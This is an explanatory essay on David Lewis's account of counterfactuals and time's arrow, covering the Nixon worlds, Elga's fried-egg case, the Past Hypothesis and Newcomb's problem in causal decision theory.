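# David Lewis's "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" and causal decision theory

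## Nixon and the button: Lewis's account of what would have happened

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something, usually false, were true, such as "If Anna had struck the match, it would have lit." Philosophers commonly explain such sentences with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, including all of history. On the usual account, the sentence about the match is true if the match lights in the worlds where Anna strikes it and everything else is as close as possible to how it really is. A theory of choice needs counterfactuals because an agent has to ask what would happen if she took each of her options. Under causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, she holds the past fixed when she answers that question.

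In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, David Lewis (1979) asks where the difference between past and future comes from. If he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow, but he doubts that there is a clearly true answer to whether yesterday would have been different too. When people suppose that something is different now, they keep relying on what they know about last year but set aside much of what they expect of next year. Lewis wanted an account of counterfactuals that would explain this asymmetry without stipulating it. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues against the general approach Lewis shares with Robert Stalnaker, but grants that it is still orthodox after some fifty years.

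### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

Sometimes people do seem to reason from a different present to a different past. Lewis borrows an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, being his usual generous self, would help. Each argument is convincing while one follows it, but their conclusions contradict each other.

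Lewis attributes this conflict to the vagueness of counterfactuals. Depending on the context, a speaker may say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. On what this report calls the standard reading, the past does not depend on the present, so the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks anyway. The second argument requires a special reading, on which the past varies with the present. A counterfactual that is true only on such a reading is called a backtracking counterfactual.

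Lewis thinks backtracking is meaningful. He thinks the argument about Jim rightly persuades us in the context it creates, and he notices that English tends to mark the shift with the clumsy phrase "would have to have been". But the persuasion doesn't last. When we consider whether Jim's pride does him any harm today, we again assume that the quarrel happened, and we conclude that his pride does no harm because Jack would turn him down if he asked. Lewis then sets the special, backtracking reading aside and studies the other one.

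Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, thinks the standard reading really is standard, and discusses a man at a tenth-floor window with no net below. If he jumped, he would be seriously injured. The man replies that he is sensible and would jump only after putting up a net, so he would be fine. People give the first verdict without prompting, but the second requires some setup. The evidence is weaker for sentences that are themselves about the past. "If there had been ice on the pond this morning, last night would have been colder" backtracks without any setup. Lewis can reply that listeners charitably pick a reading on which the speaker has a chance of being right. Even if they do, there is little reason to call the standard reading the default for sentences of this kind.

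### The fixed past

Having set aside the special reading, Lewis states an asymmetry among counterfactuals that have a false supposition about one time and a consequent about another. When the consequent concerns a later time, the counterfactual is often true even though the consequent is in fact false, which is what it means for the future to depend on the present. When the consequent concerns an earlier time, the counterfactual is true exactly when the consequent is in fact true. Lewis limits this claim to everyday circumstances and does not claim that it holds for time machines or at the edge of a black hole.

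Lewis hopes his account will explain, among other things, the direction of causation. He analysed causation as a chain of counterfactual dependences. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee 2022) traces this idea to a term paper he wrote in 1958, when he was about seventeen. If effects depend on their causes in this sense and the past does not depend on the present, then causes will not ordinarily come after their effects.

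Lewis also explains the feeling that the past is fixed and the future open. He proposes that this contrast is "nothing else than" the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence. We can bring about one future where, had we acted differently, there would have been another, but the past would have been the same whatever we did now. Lewis rejects several other explanations. We know more about the past than the future, but ignorance of history does not make history feel unsettled. The laws of nature may leave the future to chance, but we are surer of the contrast than of chancy laws, and such laws would leave the past just as open as the future. Nor can we literally change the future, since whatever happens at noon tomorrow is simply what happens then.

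Lewis assumes determinism to keep chance out of the explanation. Determinism is the thesis that any two worlds that obey the laws are exactly alike at all times or at none, so two such worlds cannot share a history up to Tuesday and then differ on Wednesday.

Lewis first tries the quickest way to get the asymmetry, which is to stipulate it. His Analysis 1 covers suppositions about a particular time. The relevant worlds are those where the supposition holds and that match ours exactly until shortly before that time, obey our laws afterwards, and differ from ours in between no more than the supposition requires. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all of them. In effect, we keep the actual past, change the present, and work out what follows under our laws.

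Lewis thinks Analysis 1 gives the right answers in a wide range of cases, but he rejects it for two reasons. It covers only suppositions about a particular time, which leaves out "If kangaroos had no tails". It also excludes by definition any dependence of the past on the present, although some physicists have taken closed timelike curves seriously and careful readers think they can follow stories of time travel. Kment imagines a traveller who sets the dial of a time machine to 1600 and arrives in that year. It seems right that she would have arrived in 1500 had she set the dial to 1500, and a definition should not exclude this.

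Analysis 2 does not mention time. A counterfactual "If A, then C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C fails. (Lewis treats impossible suppositions separately.) The analysis is incomplete until someone explains which similarities count and how much. Lewis starts from counterfactuals that are clearly true and looks for a similarity relation that would make them true, rather than deriving counterfactuals from our sense of which worlds resemble each other. As a result, Analysis 2 by itself can hardly fail a test. Hájek complains that similarity left as a "black box" yields no predictions about particular cases. The content has to come from the ranking of similarities, which Lewis developed in response to an objection.

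### Four worlds where Nixon presses the button

Kit Fine raised the objection in a 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. Suppose that no nuclear holocaust ever happens, but that there would have been one if President Nixon had pressed the button. A world where Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world where a holocaust follows. Analysis 2 therefore seems to make the counterfactual false, and to imply instead that life would have gone on much as before if Nixon had pressed the button.

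Lewis answers by comparing candidate worlds. He starts from a world w0, which may or may not be ours, where Nixon does not press the button at time t and no holocaust follows. The launch system in w0 is automatic and works perfectly, and nobody can stop an attack once it begins. Because the laws of w0 are deterministic, any world that shares its past but in which Nixon presses the button must break those laws somewhere. Lewis calls such a breach a miracle. The term is relative to w0, because the event breaks the laws of w0 but not those of the world where it happens. A regularity with an exception in a world is not a law of that world.

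World w1 matches w0 in every detail until shortly before t. Then a tiny miracle occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, no further miracle occurs, and the missiles launch. From then on the two worlds have almost nothing in common, at least on the Earth's surface. But w1 is the kind of world Analysis 1 would select, and it contains what we think would have happened. The similarity relation Lewis is looking for must therefore place w1 closer to w0 than any competing world.

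In w2, Nixon presses the button without any miracle, so the laws of w0 hold throughout. Since these laws are deterministic, w2 must differ from w0 at every moment of history, and nothing guarantees that the differences fade as one goes further back. If w2 were the closest world, backtracking would have no limit. Lewis concludes that a large region of exact match matters more for closeness than avoiding a small miracle. Jonathan Bennett, in a 1984 account that he later criticised, and more recently Cian Dorr preferred to keep the laws and let the past differ.

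Fine's candidate, w3, begins as w1 does, but just after t a second tiny miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. There is no holocaust, and for a while w3 is very similar to w0, though not exactly the same. Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling out into space. Lewis suspects that these small differences would grow, perhaps because Nixon's memoirs are more sanctimonious and affect a few hundred readers differently, but his argument does not depend on this. Since w1 must count as closer to w0 than w3 does, approximate match cannot outweigh even a small miracle, including when the match is in something as important to us as the survival of cities.

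World w4 contains a perfect cover-up. The signal dies, as in w3, but the fingerprint also vanishes, the wire cools without warming anything around it, innocent noises replace the click on the tape, and Nixon's own memory changes. Soon after t, w4 matches w0 exactly again and does so forever. But this takes different miracles in different places, such as wiping the tape and erasing an image from departing light, and each is at least as large as the miracle that made Nixon press the button. Lewis therefore holds that w4 is not among the worlds closest to w0, and concludes that even an entire future of exact match does not outweigh a big, scattered miracle.

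Put together, the comparisons yield four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big miracles, those that are widespread and of many different kinds.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local miracles as well.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, however much those facts matter to us.

On this ranking, w4 is eliminated by the first priority and w2 by the second. w3 has no more exact match with w0 than w1 does, and it loses on the third priority because it contains an extra miracle. None of the four priorities refers to past or future. The asymmetry comes from the candidate worlds. A small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from w0 after matching it exactly, but returning to an exact match takes a big miracle because pressing the button leaves so many traces. Lewis admits that if a small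 miracle could produce perfect convergence, his ranking would favour such a world no less than w1. His explanation of the asymmetry therefore depends on a contingent claim about the physical world.

This answers Fine's objection but gives the ranking little independent support, since Lewis built it to get Nixon right. Cases he did not have in mind are better tests, and Hájek supplies one. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. Lewis's second priority implies that if Hájek had clicked them at some time that year, he would have done so at midnight on New Year's Eve, because a later click allows a longer exact match. That is absurd. As Hájek observes, the comparison with w2 showed only that "a lot of" exact match is worth a small miracle, whereas the priority requires as much as possible. The Nixon case avoids this problem because it concerns one definite time. Lewis could have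 required only a lot of exact match, but his ranking would then have been vaguer.

### The moments just before

World w1 departs from w0 shortly before Nixon presses the button. To see why the departure comes early, suppose a match lay still, a foot from the striking surface, right up to t. Lewis says that if someone had struck it at t, it would not have crossed the gap instantly. He therefore allows a transition period in which the actual past passes smoothly into the supposed present, and during that period the past is not quite fixed.

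Lewis speaks of a transition period in the immediate past, but his own priorities for comparing worlds can make it much longer. In an example of Bennett's, dinosaurs roam the earth today. For that to happen without a big miracle, a world would have to diverge from ours millions of years ago. Supposing that John F. Kennedy were alive today requires a divergence decades ago. Neither supposition involves time machines, so neither falls under the exotic exceptions that Lewis set aside.

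The exceptions threaten Lewis's explanation of why the past is fixed. If being fixed just is being counterfactually independent of the present, even a transition of five seconds would be a problem, because the last five seconds should then seem less fixed than last week, and they do not.

Lewis answers that the transition might happen in many ways, through one neuron or another, so there may be no true counterfactual that describes in any detail how the immediate past would have been. Unlike the future, which depends on the present in definite ways, the past depends on it in an indefinite way at most. Lewis needs the past's dependence to be indefinite because he would find it hard to distinguish a definite one from backward causation in ordinary cases.

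The answer supports the direction of causation better than it supports the fixed past. If the last few seconds would have been different in some way, then it is false that the past would have been the same however we acted. The differences are also less indefinite when the transition is long. Kment supposes that Nixon was on the second floor and the button on the first. Nixon would then have gone downstairs before pressing it, which is quite a definite fact about the past. Lewis cannot reply that our acts never cause differences in the past, because he meant to explain causation by counterfactuals. The identity he proposed seems too strong, but he can still claim that the past before the transition would have been the same. The exceptions are small for acts within an agent's immediate reach, because the transition is short.

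### Morgenbesser's coin

The fourth priority carries "little or no" weight, and Lewis left open which. He wrote that different cases come out differently and that he would like to know why. The case that favours some weight comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In the version in Goodsell's *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021), you decline to bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads purely by chance. Surely, if you had bet, you would have won.

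For that to be true, the coin must still land heads in the closest worlds where you bet. Exact match will not ordinarily secure this, because your saying "yes" disturbs the air around the coin, so the result of the toss has to count as an approximate similarity. But Schaffer (2004) shows in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* that giving approximate similarity some weight is not enough. In his version, Lucky bets heads, the coin lands tails, and Lucky loses. In some worlds where he bets tails instead, the coin still lands tails and he wins, while in others it lands heads and he still loses. Either the result of the toss or his losing might have the wider consequences, so the fourth priority does not reliably favour the worlds where he wins.

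Two cases from Kment suggest what is missing. Bugsy has two random coin-tossing machines. He uses the first, and the coin lands heads. Most people see no reason to think it would still have landed heads if he had used the second, but they agree that it would have if someone had merely bet on it. Unlike betting, changing the machine changes the causal history of the result. Schaffer therefore proposes to count only matching facts that are causally independent of the supposition. Lucky's bet affects whether he wins but not how the coin lands, so on this proposal the coin stays as it was and Lucky wins.

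The repair works, but it brings causation into the account of counterfactuals, so anyone who also explains causation by counterfactuals, as Lewis did, is reasoning in a circle. Schaffer thinks the circle is harmless. Kment argues that the second priority has the same problem. Suppose that, in a sealed box, a random device sends a signal to one of two others, which draws lottery ticket 17. There is no reason to think 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to the other device. But a world where it did still win would match ours exactly everywhere outside the box from then on, so by the second priority that world should be the closest.

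Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* that the coin was never a fair test, because Lewis stated his priorities for deterministic worlds. He adds that in a thoroughly chancy world, the 1979 standards would make Morgenbesser's sentence true without the fourth priority, because chance events could lawfully lead you to bet and then restore an exact match with the actual future, including the coin landing heads. The same standards then have a problem with Nixon, because chance events could also restore the match after he presses the button. Lewis saw this, and in 1986 he added that a "quasi-miracle", a remarkable coincidence of chance events, also counts against similarity.

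Others deny that you would have won. Michael Slote, who first reported the case in 1978, replied that the coin might have come up differently. Loewenstein defends that reply in *Morgenbesser's Coin*. If we went back to just before the bet, changed your mind, and let events unfold again, a truly random coin might land either way. She suspects that our confidence that you would have won comes from everyday life, where chance is rarely so conspicuous. This view has a considerable drawback. If a goalkeeper saves a shot by diving right before she can see where the ball is going, the striker thinks she would have scored by aiming the other way. Goodsell concedes that on Slote's view this ordinary regret is mistaken.

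He still sides with Slote, because of an argument about infinitely many coins. The coins are isolated from one another, and by a fluke all land heads. Morgenbesser's intuition is that if all the coins but one had landed in a mixed pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, the remaining coin would still have landed heads. But adding or removing one coin never changes whether a collection is mixed in that sense, so supposing that the others are mixed is equivalent to supposing that all the coins are mixed. The same reasoning applies to every coin, so if the whole collection had been mixed, every coin would still have landed heads, which contradicts the supposition that some landed tails. The argument assumes that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences. Some philosophers, including Fine, reject that principle, but Lewis could not, because it is built into Analysis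 2.

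## A fried egg: does physics keep the past fixed?

Lewis's explanation of the fixed past depends on what he called the asymmetry of miracles. Diverging from a world like ours takes only a small miracle, but converging to it takes a big one. Without this asymmetry, a world that differs from ours until now and matches it afterward could be as close to ours as one that shares our past, and the past would depend on the present much as the future does.

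### Ripples on a pond

Lewis attributed the asymmetry of miracles to the traces that events leave. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws, guarantees the fact. Under deterministic laws, every fact has at least one determinant at every other time. Lewis thought a typical fact has very few determinants at any earlier time and a great many at any later time. A fact with several determinants at the same time is overdetermined, so he called this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination.

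Lewis took an illustration from Karl Popper: waves spread outwards from a source, like ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, but never close in from far away on a point that absorbs them, although the laws permit this too. Lewis held that each small piece of the spreading wave is enough, given the laws, to determine what happened at the source. A world where nobody drops the stone, but which matches ours exactly a minute later, has to contain all the ripples. Since each piece of ripple would guarantee a stone under our laws, each piece in that world breaks them, and the violations add up to a big miracle. Preventing the stone from being dropped takes a much smaller miracle, perhaps a few neurons firing differently in someone's brain.

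Lewis insisted that this asymmetry is contingent. A world containing a single atom would not have it, and even in our world it might fail in remote regions of space and time. If it did, the direction of causation and the openness of the future, which he based on it, would also hold only in some regions.

If the laws are chancy, all the traces of an event could vanish by luck. Lewis responded by counting such coincidences, which he called quasi-miracles, against a world's similarity to ours. A quasi-miracle has to be remarkable as well as improbable, since any long series of chance events is improbable. It would be a quasi-miracle if a monkey at a typewriter produced a 950-page dissertation, but not if it produced 950 pages of jumbled letters. Awkwardly, this commits Lewis to the claim that no quasi-miracle would have followed had Nixon pressed the button, even though there might have been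 one. He reconciles the two claims by taking "there might have been one" to mean that one would have been possible. Dunn also discusses this problem in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*.

Bennett showed in 1984 that even under determinism, the laws of motion cannot produce the asymmetry of miracles by themselves. Newton's laws permit any process to run in reverse. In w1, a tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button, and the missiles launch. If we take the complete state of w1 just after the miracle and trace it backward using the laws of w0, we get a different past that leads lawfully to the same missiles. This "Bennett world" obeys the laws of w0 throughout, and w1 matches it exactly after the tiny miracle, so converging to some worlds with our laws takes only a tiny miracle.

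Lewis replied that "same laws are not enough". The Bennett world lacks asymmetries that our world has but that no law requires. After the launch, it contains the same memories and documents as w1. These records are accurate in w1, which shares its past with w0, but false in the Bennett world, which had a different past. Lewis can accept that it is easy to converge to such a world, but his account would be in trouble if it were easy to converge to a world like ours, where the records are mostly true.

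### Gretta's egg

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that converging to our world is often easy. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Elga compares two candidates for the closest world in which she doesn't crack it. In the Fridge world, history matches ours until just before 8:00, when a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. Lewis needs this world to be the closest. The Slime world differs from ours until 8:05 and matches it exactly from then on. Elga describes how to construct it with a miracle as small as the one in Gretta's brain.

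Elga starts from the complete state of our world at 8:05. Under deterministic laws, running history backwards from that state leads to Gretta cracking the egg. To show how delicate this process is, he imagines reversing the velocity of every particle at 8:05 and letting time run forwards, so that the particles retrace their paths. The egg uncooks by giving up heat to the pan, while vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it. Together they squeeze the egg into a round shape and throw it up into its open shell, which seals around it.

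The laws allow this, but it takes extraordinary coordination. A vast number of microscopic arrangements would look like the same cooked egg in the same pan, and in nearly all of them the egg sits there and cools. A minute share of them send it back into its shell, and these are scattered among the others in tiny specks and thin strands. So nearly every state close to the reversed one is ordinary, and Elga argues that some of these ordinary states differ from the reversed one only in the positions of a few molecules in the pan. Those molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the converging waves never form, so the egg stays where it is.

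Elga's claim that such a local change is enough is empirical, and he makes it plausible but does not prove it. It is most convincing for systems whose parts interact strongly, so that a disturbance spreads fast. He thinks this is true of many everyday processes, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering.

The same change works on the original, unreversed state. If we take our world at 8:05, shift a few molecules in the pan, and run history backwards, the egg sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots. In the usual order of time, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan, slowly turns into a cold fried egg, and warms up until at 8:05 it looks freshly cooked. Then a tiny miracle moves a few molecules to where they are in our world, and from then on the two worlds match exactly, although in the altered one Gretta never cracked an egg.

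Lewis's reasoning implies that this should take a big miracle. At 8:05 our world contains many traces of the cracking, including the egg in the pan, Gretta's memory and a neighbour's video. Right after 8:05, the Slime world must contain them too. The reasoning wrongly assumes that, because Gretta never cracked the egg in that world, the traces were absent just before 8:05 and a miracle had to produce them all at once. They were already there, as false traces of a cracking that never happened. The egg had un-rotted into place, and the memory and the video had formed through similarly improbable coordinated motions of particles, all without breaking any law of motion.

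The Fridge world and the Slime world each contain one tiny miracle and a vast region of exact match, so Lewis's priorities give no reason to prefer the Fridge world. They therefore do not imply even the obvious truth that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, there would have been no fried egg in the pan at 8:05.

The error starts with the ripples. As Dunn points out, a small piece of ripple does not guarantee a stone, because the same patch of water could move in the same way without being part of a circular wave. The stone is guaranteed only by that patch together with what is happening everywhere else. Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, agrees that under deterministic laws a local event has only one determinant at any other time, typically spread over a large region. If so, there is no overdetermination in Lewis's sense, in either direction. A weaker asymmetry does exist. People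 can usually find many things after an event from which they can reasonably infer it, but few or none before it. However, a reasonable inference can have a false conclusion, as it would in the Slime world.

### Adding the second law

Lewis replied to Elga that "counter-entropic funny-business" should count against similarity just as miracles do. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would give a system the same large-scale appearance. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. In the Slime world, entropy decreases because heat flows from the cool kitchen into the hotter pan.

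Dunn turns this response into a proposal. He treats the second law as a law of a special science, like the laws of biology or economics, which need not follow from fundamental physics and may have exceptions. He then adds a new priority, avoiding violations of special-science laws, just below avoiding small miracles. If the Fridge world and the Slime world tie on everything above it, the second law makes the Fridge world closer. Dunn does not stipulate a direction of time, because his priority covers special-science laws in general, and one of them happens to distinguish past from future.

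But the two worlds may not tie. If Gretta cracked her egg very early in the history of the universe, the Slime world would match ours for much longer than the Fridge world, and would count as closer before we considered the second law. Dunn therefore changes how exact match counts. A longer match with our past beats a shorter one, and likewise for the future, but we may not weigh a match with the past against a match with the future. This treats the two directions alike, but there is little reason to accept it except that it gives the right answers. It also doesn't solve the problem of Hájek's finger click, which would still have happened at midnight on New Year's Eve, because a longer match with the past still makes a world closer.

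Including all the special sciences has its own drawback. Suppose that long ago a bolt of lightning could have prevented a crucial step towards DNA by hitting exactly the right spot. It seems true that if lightning had struck somewhere in that region, the laws of biology might have been very different. But Dunn ranks worlds where the lightning misses the spot as closer to ours, which implies that the laws of biology would have been the same. He defends the "might" sentence in the way Lewis did for quasi-miracles, and concedes that if readers find this defence forced, that is a drawback of his view.

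### A low-entropy beginning

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer begin with a puzzle in physics. Ludwig Boltzmann explained why ice melts in warm water by observing that nearly all the microscopic arrangements compatible with an ice cube in warm water lead to melting. But the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all of these arrangements also have a past with less ice in it. By Boltzmann's reasoning, the cube almost certainly formed by itself out of lukewarm water, which is as absurd as an egg forming out of slime, and for the same reason.

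Albert and Loewer respond by adding two laws to the laws of motion. One is the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a particular large-scale state of very low entropy. The other spreads probability evenly over the microscopic arrangements compatible with that state. Together they make it overwhelmingly likely that ice cubes come from bigger ice cubes and that apparent records of the past are mostly accurate.

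Loewer first considers repairing Lewis's account by counting the Past Hypothesis as a law. The Slime world would then violate a law, because it begins with high entropy, and would no longer compete. But Loewer suspects that some worlds with a low-entropy beginning match ours until a tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button. By a fantastic fluke, the act then leaves no traces, and another tiny miracle restores the match. Such a world would match ours exactly over more of history than w1 does. If even one exists, Lewis's account makes it false that pressing the button would have led to a holocaust. Loewer cannot prove that there are any. If there are, Dunn has the same problem, because the fluke violates only the second law, which Dunn ranks below exact match. Ranking the second law at the top would be closer to what Lewis suggested, but Dunn would need a reason not to rank the laws of biology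 and economics there too.

Loewer therefore replaces similarity with probability. For a person about to make a decision, he holds fixed the laws, including the Past Hypothesis, and the present macrostate, which is the large-scale state of the world without the exact state of every particle. Her decision is an event in the brain that is too small for the macrostate to settle. The probability that something would happen if she made a particular decision is its probability given the laws, the macrostate and that decision. If she bet on a fair coin, for instance, her chance of winning would be one half. The macrostate contains many records of the past but no such records of the future. Those records stay in place whatever she decides, so her decision makes no difference to the probability of the events they record. In Nixon's case, Loewer goes back to the last moment when Nixon could have decided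 to press the button. Given that decision, a nuclear war is very likely.

Flukes are not a problem for Loewer's account, because their probability is tiny. But the account covers only conditionals about probabilities, and most ordinary counterfactuals do not mention probabilities. It also holds only the large-scale past fixed. Under deterministic laws, a different decision requires a different microscopic past, and Loewer accepts that if Nixon had pressed the button, the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic way. He replies that this gives nobody control over the past, because nobody knows what the differences would be.

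*Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* (2023) reaches a similar result from an interventionist view of causation, on which causes are, roughly, things one could manipulate to change their effects. Given a low-entropy beginning, the present macrostate screens off the past, so interventions now affect only what comes later. The argument derives the direction of causation from the increase of entropy, which it takes for granted. *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis* raises a more basic objection to Albert and Loewer, who explain why there are records of the past by saying that the Past Hypothesis leaves few probable pasts and many probable futures. According to the objection, they cannot explain why the probabilities are distributed this way without relying on the records themselves.

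### Atlantis and the carp

An account that relies on records has difficulty with events that left none. Suppose that Atlantis existed but every large-scale trace of it has disappeared. Given the present macrostate, it is then very improbable that Atlantis existed. Loewer denies that anyone could erase Atlantis from the past by lifting a finger, because this probability is equally low whether or not they decide to lift it.

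Albert's version is more vulnerable, as Stradis (2022) explains in *Backward Causation*. It compares what actually happened with what would have happened in the nearest possible microscopic state. Suppose Atlantis existed but no records of it remain, and a woman keeps her fingers still. The nearest state in which she snaps them also has no records of Atlantis, so that state probably has a past without Atlantis. The existence of Atlantis therefore seems to have depended on her keeping still.

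Albert accepts that such cases are possible and replies that nobody could ever tell when one occurs. Stradis is more troubled by how many there would be. The past is full of small events that seem to have left no record, such as a carp splashing in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty. By the same reasoning, all of them would probably depend on what people do now, and backward causation would be everywhere. Stradis responds by denying that the records are gone. The splash makes a wave, which has further effects, so traces survive long after anyone could recognise them. For this to help, the scattered traces must make a difference to the macrostate, because Albert's probabilities depend on nothing finer.

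Loew (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, doubts that the Past Hypothesis helps to explain why nobody can control the past. Albert admits some influence over the past, so he has to explain why it is not control. In the Atlantis case, he says that nobody can know whether snapping her fingers would put Atlantis into history or take it out. Loew argues that this explanation would work equally well for Rome. Without the Past Hypothesis, even Rome's existence might depend on a snap of the fingers, despite all the ruins, but nobody would know in which direction, so ignorance would still rule out control.

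Ignorance does not cover every case. Frisch, another critic of Albert, describes a pianist who is unsure whether he is playing a repeated passage for the first or the second time, and who decides to play the second ending. He knows the piece well, so his decision is good evidence that he has already played the first ending. Albert answers that this link is too fragile to give the pianist control over the past, because it would break if he chose the second ending to win a million dollars. Loew agrees that the link is fragile but thinks Albert cannot explain why, since Albert introduced the Past Hypothesis to make records robust, and the pianist's decision is a record of his having played the first ending.

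Loew's objection is a serious problem for Albert's explanation of control, but Albert and Loewer still need the Past Hypothesis in their account of counterfactuals. Without it, Rome's existence could depend on a snap of the fingers. People might be unable to exploit that dependence, but it would still be false that Rome would have existed whether or not anyone snapped their fingers.

Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects more generally to the approach that Lewis, Albert and Loewer share. They try to evaluate counterfactuals without mentioning past or future, and then trace the asymmetry to some feature of the world. But the world contains many asymmetries in time. Finding one that yields the right answers does not show that it explains why the past fails to depend on the present, since a philosopher may have designed the method to yield those answers.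 Fernandes thinks one must first say what counterfactuals are for.

Fernandes's own method is to go back to the latest time when the supposed event was about as likely as not, and to ask how probable the consequence was, given the event and what had happened by then. Suppose Clare meets a friend at a café. If she had failed to turn up, she would probably have had some mishap on the way and sent a text to explain. This is backtracking, and Fernandes allows it because she thinks counterfactuals of this kind help people reason about evidence. People who want to know what they can control may need different counterfactuals. In her view, Lewis's approach runs into trouble because it uses a single relation for both purposes.

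It is fair to accuse Lewis of working backwards from the answers, since he openly chose his similarity relation that way. Loewer has more of a defence, because his conditionals give the probabilities that matter to someone making a decision, and people whose degrees of belief are close to those probabilities are more likely to get what they want.

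## Newcomb's problem: does the prediction depend on the choice?

An agent is usually unsure what would happen if she took each of her options. Decision theorists represent how strongly she believes something by a probability, called a credence, and how much she wants an outcome by a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Similarly, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 is worth $10 on average. Rival theories all recommend the option with the highest expected utility but differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it. An option can make an outcome more probable by causing it, or merely by being evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the causal contribution.

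Robert Nozick published a problem in 1969 in which the two differ. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now can affect what is in the box. She cares only about money, so dollars can stand for utility.

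Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news. Learning that she had taken one box would make her 99% confident of a million, and learning that she had taken both would make her 99% confident of an empty box:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT would favour taking one box even if the predictor were much less reliable. Lewis shows in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that it does so whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, it only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

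A causal decision theorist starts from the agent's present credence p that the million is in the box. Her choice does not influence the contents, so the same p applies to both options. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

EDT's advice looks worse in medical cases. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer $1,000,000. On the usual version of EDT she should refrain, because smoking would be bad news that she probably has the lesion, even though refraining would not remove it. Lewis called this "managing the news" and compared it to playing the ostrich. Some defenders of EDT reply that she can already feel her urge to smoke, so she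 learns nothing new by giving in to it. Lewis accepted this for agents who know their own minds perfectly, but he wanted a theory that also worked for agents who don't.

### Two formulas

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion of Stalnaker's, put counterfactuals directly into the calculation of expected utility:

U(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) × V(O)

Here A is an act, O ranges over the possible outcomes, V(O) is the value of an outcome, and C is the agent's credence. The arrow stands for a counterfactual, so C(A □→ O) is her credence that O would result if she did A. EDT uses the same formula but replaces C(A □→ O) with C(O | A), her credence in O given that she does A.

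Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. On the standard reading, "If I took only the opaque box, I would get a million" is true if and only if the million is already there. Her credence in it is therefore 0.5, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. On a backtracking reading, if she took only the opaque box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, so her credence in the same sentence rises to 0.99. The formula then gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, as EDT does. The formula therefore supports taking both boxes only if something else rules out backtracking.

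The formula also assumes that each act always has a definite outcome that would result from it. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, by Gallow, gives an example of what goes wrong without this assumption. Someone offers to sell you a bet for $100 that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is true neither that you would win nor that you would lose, your credence in each counterfactual is zero. The bet then has an expected utility of zero, the same as declining it, although taking it would certainly cost you at least $99.

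Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, gives a formula that avoids this:

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her available acts. V(AK) is the value she expects from doing A if K is true. When outcomes involve chance, K can specify the chances that each act would produce. She weights each K by her credence in it, without conditioning on which act she will choose, because her choice does not influence which K is true.

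Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, set out Newcomb's problem with one dependency hypothesis for each possible state of the opaque box:

| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both is better in each column, so no distribution of credence between the columns can make one box the better choice.

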